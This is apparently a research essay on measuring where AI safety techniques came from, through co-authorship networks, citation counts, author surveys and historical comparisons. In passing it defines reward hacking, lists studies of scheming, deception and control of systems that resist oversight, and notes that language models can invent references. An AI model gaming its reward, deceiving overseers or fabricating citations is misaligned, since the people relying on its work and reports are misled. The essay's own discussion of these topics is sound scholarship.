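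Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because they considered citations noisy, an imperfect signal of whether readers had taken in an idea, and complicated by having a direction. Co-authorship is a sensible choice for studying collaboration, but the direction of citations is what makes them most useful for tracing lineage. Suppose a university team publishes a method in 2018, and a company team that has never met them builds on it in 2021 and cites the paper. A citation network links the later work to the earlier, but a co-authorship network doesn't connect them. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship misses "passive influence". A co-authorship network also links two people who once wrote a survey together, even if neither ever used the other's methods.

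Co-authorship is more useful for finding omitted influences. If a paper closely resembles earlier work it doesn't cite, and the two papers share an author or a frequent collaborator, the idea could easily have spread through that person. That is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the earlier work influenced the later paper.

The study can't settle the dispute over credit because it counts both claimants as safety researchers. Its safety keywords include "power-seeking" and "corrigibility" from the alignment community, and "out-of-distribution" and "explainability" from academic machine learning. Even a complete split between safety and ethics researchers wouldn't show whether university researchers and forum writers learned from each other.

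*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 forum post by a group of social science PhD students, is a smaller study that gives a much more positive picture of the field. The students linked the people who wrote 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, and over 95% of the 1,815 authors were in a single connected network. Universities were the most central institutions, while Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind ranked much lower even though they had produced the most papers.

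The connectedness is less surprising than it looks, because a single paper with 60 authors joins 1,770 pairs of people. The students also picked the papers by hand to represent what practitioners see as the canon. They started with landmark papers and checked their choices against reading lists from LessWrong (a forum closely tied to the alignment community), a Berkeley research centre, a Harvard course and a safety textbook. Well-known papers from a few reading lists are likely to share authors. The students acknowledged in a reply to a commenter that universities may also look more central than they are, since people on nonprofit fellowships might list their graduate programme as their affiliation.

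The data on authors who changed affiliations matter more for tracing origins. Fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career. If a researcher develops a method at a university and refines it at a company, both the university and the company have a fair claim to it, and sorting papers by institution would not settle where it came from.

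The students seriously considered adding citations, but explained in the comments that they couldn't find a convincing way to adjust for the age of papers, and that a citation is more ambiguous than co-authorship. They added that they were studying collaboration "rather than influence", so their results are little evidence about whether citations can measure influence.

### How the boundary of safety moves the credit

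Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, made an early attempt to quantify the AI safety literature. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including explainability and reward hacking (a system finding a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted). They adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results they sampled from Scopus were relevant. They found that the literature grew rapidly from 2015, driven most by work on interpretability and explainability.

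The mapped literature seems to have had little to do with today's language models. The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees (1,017 articles) and fuzzy systems (929). Reward hacking and interruptibility, which interested the alignment community more, had few papers. Juric and colleagues warned that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only as preprints, blog posts and comments, which they thought made researchers more likely to reinvent each other's ideas. If they were right, some similarities between forum and university work are independent discoveries.

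Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also used academic databases, searching Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023 for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references to and from 11 influential works, then read the candidates and kept 383. They mapped terms instead of papers, linking two terms if they appeared in the same title or abstract. The terms formed four groups: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (training a system on labelled examples), and adversarial attacks.

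They argued that these groups are a strong reason to see AI safety as a natural extension of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. This is another claim about origins, and it is based on resemblance. Researchers who study noisy data and engineers who build reliable aircraft both care about robustness, but the map doesn't show that either group read the other's work.

The search terms shaped the result as well. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noise and outliers, which were the most common type of risk in the review. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included work on corrigibility and self-modifying agents. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on those subjects appears, though they acknowledged that these are central platforms for some communities.

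A narrower definition of safety research shifts credit away from universities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how AI research treats harm to Black people, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The study counted papers as safety research if they dealt mainly with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and confirmed 2,182 such papers. Research on fooling a language model counted as safety, while research on fooling an image classifier counted as reliability. Much of the largest cluster in the CSET study, on adversarial examples, would therefore not count as safety research. This definition could exclude academic work that led to a current technique before citation tracing begins.

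Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, calling their definitions "a design choice" and noting that Roytburg and Miller's broader safety class includes robustness and explainability. But the alignment community doesn't gain much from their count either, since only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling systems that might resist oversight. The community has written a great deal about these subjects, but little of it appears in the main programmes of the ten conferences.

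Another way to map the literature is to identify the organisations and funders behind each paper. Between 2019 and mid-2026, the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers, and a language model classified 2,328 of them as safety research. About 600 of these had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, through the authors' affiliations or the acknowledgements. The share with such a link fell from 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in the incomplete data for 2026, so most of the recent growth seems to have come from outside the established safety organisations.

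These figures are based on grants and affiliations, so they don't measure the alignment community's share of the credit. The organisations include Google DeepMind, the fellowship programme MATS and Mila, an academic institute in Montreal. A grant or affiliation can show who made a paper possible, but not which earlier methods it used. For example, a paper funded by Open Philanthropy could rest entirely on university research. A forum post could also have been the starting point for a paper with no such link.

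Using citations to build a corpus can also distort it. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers. Its creator collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them and had the AI model Claude select about 3,000 as safety research. The database now has close to 4,000 papers. This method finds work that cites the starting papers, but not the earlier work they drew on or later safety papers that don't cite them. The database therefore can't show how common it is for safety researchers to cite the starting papers, since nearly all of its papers do and most were included for that reason.

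University papers on fooling image classifiers and Alignment Forum posts that never became papers show how much these choices matter.

| Study | University paper on fooling image classifiers | Alignment Forum post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Juric and colleagues | Included if the robustness search finds it | Mostly missing |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Included only if an alignment bibliography lists it or the classifier adds it | Included |
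| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Included if its stated motive is safe AI | Left out |
| Roytburg and Miller | Included if it matches a keyword and passes the filter | Left out |
| Silva and Oduro | Counted as reliability, not safety | Left out |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Included only if it is a starting paper or cites three of them | Mostly missing |

Only Kirchner and colleagues give forum posts full weight, but their study has the weakest coverage of outside academic work. No corpus here covers both well enough to compare them fairly.

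Small technical decisions can matter as much as how the field is defined. Kirchner and colleagues used their classifier to look for alignment papers they had missed, and added every arXiv paper that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers to the original 707. A stricter cut-off would have given a much smaller field.

### Citations between fields

None of these studies measures how often academic machine learning safety and the alignment community cite each other, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. The study that counted the conference papers suggests a possible next step of checking whether papers from safety organisations cite independent ones.

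The closest study is *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), which compares two neighbouring technical fields, research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so that the language model learns to produce higher-scoring answers. An evaluation metric scores a system's output, such as a translation, to measure how well the system performs. The two do nearly the same job, so one might expect researchers in each field to read the other's work.

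Gehrmann took up to 300 papers a year on metrics and up to 300 on reward models, from 2021 to 2025, and collected their references, about 10,000 a year for each field. He classed a cited paper as metrics research if its title or abstract contained "metric", and as reward-model research if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Almost 40% of the references in reward-model papers were to other papers classed as reward-model research, and fewer than 10% of references crossed between the two fields.

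Gehrmann warned that the exact numbers depend on the keywords. There is also no baseline to say whether 10% is low. One way to supply it is to compare the share of references that go to a field with that field's share of everything the authors could have cited:

citation ratio = (share of A's references that go to B) / (B's share of the citable papers)

Suppose 8% of the references in reward-model papers go to papers on metrics. If metrics papers make up 20% of the relevant literature, the ratio of the two shares is 0.4, and reward-model researchers are neglecting the field. If metrics papers make up 2%, the ratio is 4, and reward-model researchers cite them far more than chance would predict.

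Gehrmann's case rests on an experiment as well as citations. Researchers who built a benchmark for reward models had concluded from their results that difficult translations called for more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tested any translation metric. Gehrmann tested one from 2022 called CometKiwi. It picked the better of two Chinese translations of an English text 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. Still, a useful tool existed that the researchers hadn't tried, which is better evidence of separation than a missing reference.

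The same method could compare universities with the alignment community, but it would first require deciding which papers belong to which. Gehrmann could sort papers by topic using a few words. Communities are harder to separate, because a university student on a safety fellowship who writes with company researchers arguably belongs to three of them. The count would also need to follow chains of citations. In reward-model research, 62% of references are to papers less than two years old, so a paper that builds on an older university method may cite only a recent paper that used it, and a count of direct citations would credit the recent paper.

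## Studies that check references against authors, texts and histories

Counting citations between universities and the alignment community would measure influence only as accurately as reference lists record it. Researchers in other sciences have tested reference lists by asking authors how each reference contributed to their work, by reading papers for influences the authors left out, and by comparing citations with a written history of a discovery. Surveys of authors are best at finding courtesy citations, and close reading is best at finding omitted influences.

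### What authors say about their own references

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, surveyed researchers about papers they had published in 2015. They emailed 63,049 corresponding authors in early 2018, and about 15% finished the survey. 9,380 authors in 15 fields rated 17,154 references, usually two from the same paper.

The main question was how much the reference had influenced the research choices in the author's paper. The lowest of the five ratings meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference, which is close to asking whether the paper depended on it.

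| Influence on the citing paper | What the answer meant | Share of references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very minor or minor | The paper would have been very similar without it, or it affected a small part, such as a few sentences of discussion | 53.6% |
| Moderate | It affected an important part, such as an additional analysis | About 29% |
| Major or very major | It affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method, or motivated the whole project | 17.6% |

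A reference that added a sentence to the discussion had some influence, so fewer than 54% of the citations were pure courtesy. But someone tracing a technique mainly wants the references in the bottom row, and fewer than one in five are there.

The chance that a reference had a major influence rose with the cited paper's citation count, from 6.2% at one citation to 15.6% at 1,000 and 20.6% at 10,000. This is evidence against Gilbert's suggestion that authors cite respected papers to borrow their prestige, or at least against the idea that they mostly do so. It also gives some support to Toner and Acharya's description of the most-cited safety papers as foundational. But even for a paper with 10,000 citations, about four in five new citations would not reflect a major influence.

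Those percentages come from a statistical model that compares references by the same author and adjusts for things such as the author's expertise. They look low next to the overall figure of 17.6%, since few of the papers in the survey can have had thousands of citations. One likely reason is that the model predicts a typical author's answers, while the overall figure includes some authors who rated nearly everything as important. The increase is therefore more informative than the exact percentages. Most of the increase occurs among the most cited papers. In many fields, references to papers with 0 to 100 citations were about equally likely to matter.

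Authors might overstate a famous paper's influence because it sounds better. To test for this, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of the authors they surveyed how often the paper had been cited and how it ranked in its field. Seeing a low rank made authors rate a paper's quality slightly lower, but it had no measurable effect on how much influence they reported. The team concluded that this bias was fairly small. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers usually already know which papers in their field are famous.

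### References found early and references found late

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, an earlier version of the same study, also sorted references by when authors had found them. Authors had found about 58% before the project or in its early stages, such as design and data collection, and the rest while analysing results, drafting the paper or going through peer review.

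The early references came more often from colleagues, talks and classes, and the later ones from database searches. References found during drafting had an average influence rating about one point lower on the five-point scale than those found before the project began, and authors' knowledge of their contents was lower by about the same amount. The published version drops the two-phase division but keeps the finding that authors tend to discover highly cited papers earlier and through people they know.

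The difference matters for lineage because a paper can't have inspired a project if the authors found it while writing up. Suppose a company team develops a training method, then searches Google Scholar for related work and cites three university papers that describe something similar. Its reference list looks just like that of a team that read the three papers first and built on them. The citations are honest in both cases and establish who has priority, but only the second team depended on the university work.

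### Citations judged by readers, and citations nobody read

Before surveys of this size, researchers mostly sorted references by reading the papers. Nicolaisen describes a 1975 study in which Moravcsik and Murugesan classified 706 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics. They judged 41% to be perfunctory, meaning the citing paper didn't really need them, and 14% to be negative. In the same year, Chubin and Moitra applied their own categories to 43 physics articles and found only 20% nonessential and 5% negative. Both studies covered physics, yet their figures differ by a factor of two or more, so the choice of categories clearly has a large effect.

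Readers, unlike authors, will also probably mark a reference as perfunctory if the paper shaped the author's thinking but gets only a brief mention. Cano (1989) asked engineers to classify the references in their own articles, using categories based on Moravcsik and Murugesan's, and they called 26% nonessential. But as Nicolaisen points out, authors are often partly unaware of why they cited one source and not another, and no questionnaire can recover a reason that the author never noticed.

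A reference's purpose gives some indication of how much it mattered. *The Psychology of Referencing in Psychology Journal Articles* reports a survey in which 49 psychologists rated the importance of every reference in one of their own papers. They gave higher ratings to references they had cited for ideas or to justify their methods and analyses than to those cited for general background, limitations or future research. The place, length and number of mentions also helped to predict importance, which is useful for labelling citations automatically.

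Some authors cite papers they haven't read. Broadus was not the only one to find copied misprints. Nicolaisen also mentions a 2003 study by Simkin and Roychowdhury, which reported that almost 80% of misprints were repeats. This figure doesn't measure the share of cited works that went unread, partly because copying a correct reference leaves no trace. More recently, the blog post *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices* (2025) attributed the spread of a myth about uncited articles to careless referencing.

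Authors may also add citations because an editor or reviewer pressed them to. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention research on this by Wilhite and Fong (2012). Their preprint gave a figure for how many authors had experienced such pressure, but the published version omits it, so it is safer to treat coercion as a known practice whose frequency is uncertain. In the preprint, references found during peer review had the lowest quality ratings. Coercion could be part of the reason, though reviewers also point authors to relevant work they had missed.

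### Influences missing from the reference list

The best-known attempt to measure omitted influence is *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), by the biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts. They picked 15 papers at random from the history of genetics, a subject they knew well, and identified the earlier work that each paper evidently used. According to Nicolaisen, the 15 papers needed at least 719 references to cover these influences but contained only 216, or 30%. The best paper covered 64%, and the worst had no references. Ten years later, the MacRobertses wrote that 30% was also typical of botany, zoology, ethology, sociology and psychology, the other fields they knew.

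The 30% figure depends heavily on what they counted as influence. *What's wrong with citation analysis?*, a Scientific American blog post, quotes a later definition of theirs, under which a work influences an author when the text shows that the author used it, "either directly or through secondary sources". Under this definition, if a paper takes a fact from a review article and cites only the review, the experiment that established the fact is an uncited influence. Someone who follows chains of citations would still reach the experiment, because the review cites it. The 30% therefore describes direct references, and a trace that follows longer chains might recover much more.

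But the MacRobertses could count an influence only if it was visible in the text. An idea from a conversation, or a talk that persuaded the author to abandon another approach, would usually leave nothing for them to find. The 719 is therefore a minimum, and the true share of influences cited could be below 30%. They recognised the problem, and wrote in 1996 that anyone who wants to know what influenced a piece of research has to go to the laboratory, watch the scientist at work and read the notebooks.

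In *Validation of Citation Analysis* (1997), Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, called it an "irrelevant truism" that papers don't list all their influences. He also objected that the MacRobertses relied on their own subjective judgement of what the influences were. He thought a paper only needs to cite most of the relevant articles that led up to it, which in a fast-moving field might all come from the last several years. He recommended tracing an older scientist's influence by starting with the early literature and mapping how the field developed from there.

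This is a reasonable defence of reference lists, but it makes a lineage depend on every step in the chain. If authors cite each thing they depend on with probability c, and the steps are independent, the chance that a chain of n steps survives in the references is

c × c × ... × c = cⁿ

A three-step chain is complete 22% of the time if c is 60%, and less than 3% of the time if c is the MacRobertses' 30%. Ideas that spread widely are easier to trace because they can reach a paper by several routes. With c at 60%, if the same idea reached a paper by five separate three-step chains, there is about a 70% chance that at least one chain is complete. Citation tracing is therefore much more likely to find the origins of a method that many groups discussed than those of one that passed through a few people.

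Other defenders argued that omissions matter less in large samples. Nederhof and Van Raan wrote in 1987 that valid patterns would emerge from a big enough sample even if the references in every paper were largely arbitrary. In *The significance of bibliographic references* (1987), Small defended references in the aggregate, replying to another of the MacRobertses' papers. Cole and Cole had already assumed in 1972 that authors who leave out less influential work do so at random.

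The two sides' real disagreement was over the assumption of randomness. In *Validation of Citation Analysis*, a reply to Garfield's letter with the same title, MacRoberts (1997) said that Garfield had privately agreed that authors don't cite all their influences and that individual authors may be biased. As far as he could tell, only one disagreement was left: "Gene thinks that biased citing is random and I think it is nonrandom." Two decades later, in *The mismeasure of science*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2018) were still complaining that critics had brushed their arguments aside.

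Nicolaisen describes a 2004 study by White that gives some evidence against one kind of nonrandom bias, a general preference for citing big names. It found that authors cite people at every level of reputation and perhaps slightly favour the less well known. It didn't test whether authors treat two communities differently, which is the bias that would matter in a dispute between academia and the alignment community. MacRoberts's objections were also mainly about using citations to evaluate scientists. Someone who wants to know where a method came from can use a single informative reference, even if the rest of the list is badly incomplete.

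### Asimov's history of DNA and the citation network

Garfield, Sher and Torpie (1964), in *The Use of Citation Data in Writing the History of Science*, compared citations with the history told in *The Genetic Code*, Isaac Asimov's popular book about the discoveries that explained how DNA directs the making of proteins. Asimov had written it largely from memory, without using the original papers or their references, so his account was fairly independent of the citations.

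The team found 40 discoveries in the book, from the isolation of the first amino acids in 1820 to work on the genetic code in the early 1960s, and matched them to 65 articles. They then drew one network of the 43 connections Asimov had described or implied between discoveries, and another of the connections between discoveries through the references in the 65 articles.

In the second network, the team linked a later article to an earlier discovery if the article cited the paper for that discovery or, failing that, closely related work by the same people. If a discovery still had no link to any earlier one, they looked for a connection through an intermediate paper. They rated the indirect links as strong or weak.

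| Link in the citation network | Asimov also made the connection | Asimov did not make it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 15 | 10 |
| Strong indirect | 7 | 16 |
| Weak indirect | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 31 |

The citation network contained 28 of Asimov's 43 connections, or 65%. If its 59 links had been placed at random among the 780 possible pairs of the 40 discoveries, about three would have matched Asimov's. The actual match is much higher, although random placement is too easy a test because discoveries that are close in subject and time are more likely to be connected in both accounts.

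Direct citations alone recovered only 15 of the 43 connections, or 35%. Adding indirect links recovered 13 more of Asimov's connections, but also produced 21 that he hadn't made. Garfield and colleagues expected that a larger index would reveal intermediate papers between most of the unlinked discoveries. That would raise the agreement with Asimov, but a network in which nearly everything is connected is little help in identifying which connections mattered. Anyone tracing a safety technique through long chains of papers has the same problem.

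Asimov's book was also an imperfect standard, since he could have forgotten a real influence or connected two discoveries because they made a good story. Garfield and colleagues wrote that the 31 extra links ranged from perfunctory mentions to strong dependencies that Asimov had not described, but they didn't say how many were of each kind. All three also had an interest in the result, because they worked for the company that produced the Science Citation Index.

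The study's examples may be its most useful part. Watson and Crick announced the structure of DNA in two 1953 articles whose reference lists were so short that they were almost useless for tracing what the work depended on. A brief paper that Watson published with Rich in 1954 cited four of the earlier discoveries directly, including Chargaff's work on the composition of DNA and Wilkins's X-ray studies. The team used only the original announcements to make the test stricter. Someone reconstructing a lineage has no reason to be so strict, and should read the longer papers the same people wrote soon afterwards.

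Eleven of the 40 discoveries, including Mendel's laws of inheritance and Pauling and Corey's helical structure of proteins, had no citation link to an earlier one. Garfield and colleagues saw the missing links as a sign of originality, and Asimov had also given no predecessor for seven of the eleven. But he did give predecessors for the other four, so a missing link can equally be an omission. The network also contained only discoveries that Asimov had chosen, so work with no links inside it may have drawn heavily on papers outside it.

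Citations also led the team to work that Asimov had left out. They looked for scientists who were cited in articles on at least three different discoveries but had written none of the 65 articles themselves. They found 26 and examined one paper by each of four. A 1956 paper by Rich and Davies, which showed that two strands of RNA-like molecules could form a helix, seemed to deserve a place in the history. The other three papers were harder to judge because at least two mattered mainly for their laboratory methods. The team suggested that historians might have paid too little attention to methods.

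That is encouraging for the study of safety techniques, which are methods. A historian of big ideas can easily leave out the paper that explained how to do the experiment, but people who used the method have a practical reason to cite it. Someone could test the timeline in *A genealogy of AI safety* the way Garfield and colleagues tested Asimov's book. The test would work best on claims about particular papers, such as the line from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to the 2017 paper on human preferences.

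### How unequal citation shifts the credit

If authors omit some kinds of influences more often than others, their reference lists misrepresent what influenced them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group of safety papers had 100 influences, 50 academic papers and 50 forum posts. The authors cited 60% of the academic papers and 30% of the forum posts, perhaps because they thought reviewers would not respect a forum post. Their reference lists then contain 30 academic papers and 15 forum posts, so two thirds of the references are academic, although only half of the influences were.

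In general, let p be the true academic share of influence, a the proportion of academic influences that authors cite, and f the proportion of forum influences that they cite. The academic share of the references, s, is

s = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

Dividing the top and bottom by f leaves only the ratio of the two rates, r = a / f:

s = (p × r) / (p × r + 1 − p)

Solving this for p gives a way to correct the references:

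p = s / (s + r × (1 − s))

In the example, s is 2/3 and r is 2, so p = (2/3) / (2/3 + 2/3) = 1/2, which is the true share.

Only the ratio between the two citation rates matters for these shares. If authors had cited 10% of the academic influences and 5% of the forum ones, the references would still be two thirds academic. If they had cited 30% of each, the MacRobertses' figure, the shares would be correct even though most of the influences were missing. Garfield was right that incomplete references can be useful in the aggregate, but only if authors omit academic and forum influences at the same rate.

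If the references are two thirds academic, the true share depends heavily on r:

| Ratio of citation rates (r) | Example: academic rate, forum rate | True academic share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 30%, 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 30%, 30% | 67% |
| 2 | 60%, 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 60%, 15% | 33% |

A larger sample would not help to choose between these rows, because it would contain no information about r. Measuring r would take a separate study. It could draw a random sample of safety papers, ask each paper's authors to list everything that influenced it, including forum posts and conversations, and then check which of those items the paper cites. The results would have the weaknesses of any survey, such as respondents' poor memory and loyalty to their own community.

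The formula also assumes that every reference records a real influence, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found that many don't. Suppose the papers in the example also contain 55 courtesy citations, 45 to academic papers and 10 to forum posts. That makes 100 references, 75 of them academic. Putting s = 75% and r = 2 into the correction gives an estimate of 60% for the true share, which is still too high. One would have to remove the courtesy citations before correcting for the omissions. If authors want to impress academic readers, courtesy citations and omissions both inflate the academic share.

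The calculation also counts every influence equally, though a forum post might have motivated a whole paper while an academic paper supplied a minor detail. Weighting each influence by its importance would leave the algebra unchanged, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

Disputes about a single paper need a different calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance, judging from everything except the references, that a particular forum post influenced a particular paper. Authors cite 30% of the forum posts that influence them, and assume for simplicity that they never cite one that didn't. If the reference is missing, the chance that the post was an influence is

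(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%

So the missing reference lowers the probability only from 50% to 41%. For an academic paper that authors would cite 60% of the time, the probability falls further, to 29%. The result depends on the citation rates themselves, not only on their ratio. If authors cited 95% of the forum posts that influenced them, a missing reference would lower the probability to about 5%.

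This is why a missing citation is weak evidence in the argument over reinvented interpretability methods. Its exact weight depends on how often interpretability papers cite the work they draw on, which studies of other sciences don't measure.

### How far the results apply to machine learning

The survey covered 15 fields, but computer science was not one of them. The closest were electrical and electronic engineering and telecommunications. The results were fairly consistent across fields, though, and in 13 of the 15 the most common answer was that a reference had a minor influence. Machine learning is unlikely to be completely different, so a reasonable guess is that around half of its references also did little to shape the papers that cite them.

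The relation between fame and influence is a less reliable guide for machine learning. Teplitskiy and colleagues chose fields largely by how often the fields' leading journals were cited, and they warned that the results might not hold where such measures matter less. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences and as preprints. They also build on shared datasets and software, and a paper might cite the source of a standard dataset because every experiment used it. That reference is essential in one sense, but another dataset could often have led to the same result.

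The MacRobertses' 30% figure is even harder to apply here. It comes from 15 papers in the history of genetics, and their claim that it was typical covered biology and the social sciences but not computing. Garfield's remark about fast-moving fields probably applies better, since most of the references in Gehrmann's study of reward-model research were recent. Following citations back through recent papers can recover older work if those papers cite it.

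Many of the discoveries in Asimov's history date from a time when scientists cited much less than they do now. Garfield and colleagues thought citation analysis was most reliable for work after about 1925. Modern safety papers have longer reference lists than Watson and Crick's announcement did, which should make direct links easier to find, but longer lists can also contain more courtesy citations.

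None of these studies covers references that authors get from language models, since even the most recent survey asked about papers from 2015. A model can produce a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. This is the less serious problem for citation tracing, because such a reference usually won't match any record in the database and will drop out of the network. It could do more harm if other authors copied it, as they copy misprints, until it looked like a real source.

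A real paper that a model suggests is harder to deal with. Researchers might develop a method, ask a language model what their draft should cite, and add an older paper it finds with a very similar method. This is good scholarship, because the older authors have priority. But the citation makes an independent discovery look derivative, and the similarity between the methods makes the false lineage especially convincing. The references that Teplitskiy's respondents found late in a project would have given the same false impression. Language models could make this more common by making late searches quicker and more thorough.

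The opposite error can occur when a model suggests an idea that it learned from a forum post or an old conference paper, because the researchers may not know the source. The older work then shaped the new method, but nobody involved could have cited it, and asking the researchers afterwards would not reveal it.

These problems will affect future attempts to trace safety techniques more than they affect current disputes. The reference lists in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) and in early interpretability work were written before language models could do this kind of search.

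## What company papers, forum posts and conversation leave out

The surveys and close readings of references all start from a published paper with a reference list, but much of the work behind safety techniques never appears in one. Companies keep some of their research private, and forum posts usually credit earlier work through links that citation databases don't collect. Mentors may never write down the advice they give.

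### How company-funded papers cite

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) compares AI papers by who funded them. It uses 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences in Scopus, a large citation database, with about 1.8 million references. The main comparisons cover 2018 to 2022. The study sorts the papers into three groups using the funder names that Scopus extracts from their acknowledgements.

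| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations received | Average age of references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 5.08 years (5.03 in the text) |

To measure insularity, they calculated what share of the references in company-funded papers went to other company-funded papers, and subtracted the average of that share across all three groups:

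insularity = X − (X + Y + Z) / 3

X is the share for company-funded papers, and Y and Z are the shares for the other two groups. The result was about 2 percentage points. Because X is also part of the average, this understates the gap. Rearranging the formula gives

X − (Y + Z) / 2 = 1.5 × insularity

so company-funded papers gave about 3 percentage points more of their references to company-funded work than the other groups did. The papers had about 36 references each, so the difference comes to roughly one reference per paper.

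That is a small effect, and by the same measure the other two groups favoured their own work even more. This makes the title's claim of "greater insularity" for company-funded papers hard to accept. The comparison between groups is not conclusive either way, because a gap in percentage points tends to be smaller for a small group. But company-funded papers drew mostly on outside work in 2022, when only 15% of their references went to other company-funded papers.

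The preference for recent work is also slight. Gnewuch and colleagues measured a reference's age as the citing paper's year minus the cited paper's year. On average, references in company-funded papers were only about three months younger than those in unfunded papers. In all three groups, authors most often cited papers from two years earlier. Tracing a technique from the 2000s will usually require going through more recent papers, whoever funded the work.

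Citations in the other direction favour companies more clearly. By 2021, papers at these conferences were citing company-funded papers more often than would be expected from the number of such papers. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that this is partly because companies produce widely used tools, such as Meta's software library PyTorch. A reference to PyTorch shows that a team used the software, but it is not evidence that the team took a safety idea from Meta.

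These results are weak evidence about safety research in particular, because the study covers all kinds of AI work, including computer vision and web search. It also classifies papers by funding rather than by where the authors worked, so a university group with a Google grant counts as company-funded, while a team of Google employees who name no funder may count as unfunded. Even a major database can have gaps in the formal literature. Gnewuch and colleagues couldn't match NeurIPS, one of the most important machine learning conferences, in their version of Scopus, so they left it out and used another conference, ICML, instead.

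The data also stop in 2022, about when company publishing began to change. The share of conference papers with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that companies were moving to cheaper and faster outlets, and give the technical reports on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4 as examples.

### What companies don't publish

A company can cite generously and still publish little. Suppose a company develops ten safety methods, publishes papers on two, and cites all the published work those two drew on. Its papers would do well on any test of citation practice, but nobody outside the company could trace the other eight methods. If one of the eight had led to a published method, that step would be missing from the published method's history. And if a university team later developed one of the unpublished methods independently, the team would look like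 its only inventor.

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse, less than one a month per company. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about mechanistic interpretability and 10 about robustness.

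These numbers are a poor guide to how much work the companies did on each subject. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, while some robustness research could help attackers get around a model's defences. Companies therefore have more reason to keep robustness work private. They may also hold back safety research that has national security implications or would help competitors build more capable systems, and some work may go unpublished because staff don't want to write a paper. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, but the companies could have been working on it without publishing.

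The count also depended on how they searched. An error in their code had excluded some papers from an earlier version. The arXiv search would miss a paper whose first author was a university researcher, even if most of the other authors worked at a company. Such a paper would be counted only if the company had posted it on its own site.

Transformer reports that companies including OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. The former employee said this influenced which projects people took on, because few wanted to spend months on work they might not be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said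 that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

This testimony comes from a few people and is mostly about one company, so it can't show how much research the companies withheld. It suggests, though, that the missing papers are not a random sample. If reviewers are more likely to block bad news, the public record will contain more of a company's successful techniques than of the failures that led to them. A team may choose one training method because another produced alarming results, and the paper on the successful method could leave out the experiment that most influenced the choice.

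Companies also describe safety work in system cards, the documents they release with a new model to explain how they tested it and what safeguards it has. No study appears to have measured how well system cards credit the sources of the methods they mention, and Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. System cards might be expected to credit sources less than research papers do, since each card is about a particular model and its readers mainly want to know how that model behaves. Someone could start by listing the safety methods in a few system cards and checking how many come with a reference to the work that introduced them.

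### Why forum posts are hard to find in citation databases

A forum post can be public and widely read yet almost absent from the citation record, partly because it is hard to cite. Journal articles usually have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that helps databases match references to the right document. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a short forum post from 2023, complained that neither site offered an easy way to cite a post in an academic paper, although the mathematics site MathOverflow did. A later post, *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, also asked for a citation tool. Someone involved in running the site replied that they would accept one if somebody built it, and mentioned that some authors appear only under usernames, which makes their posts awkward to cite.

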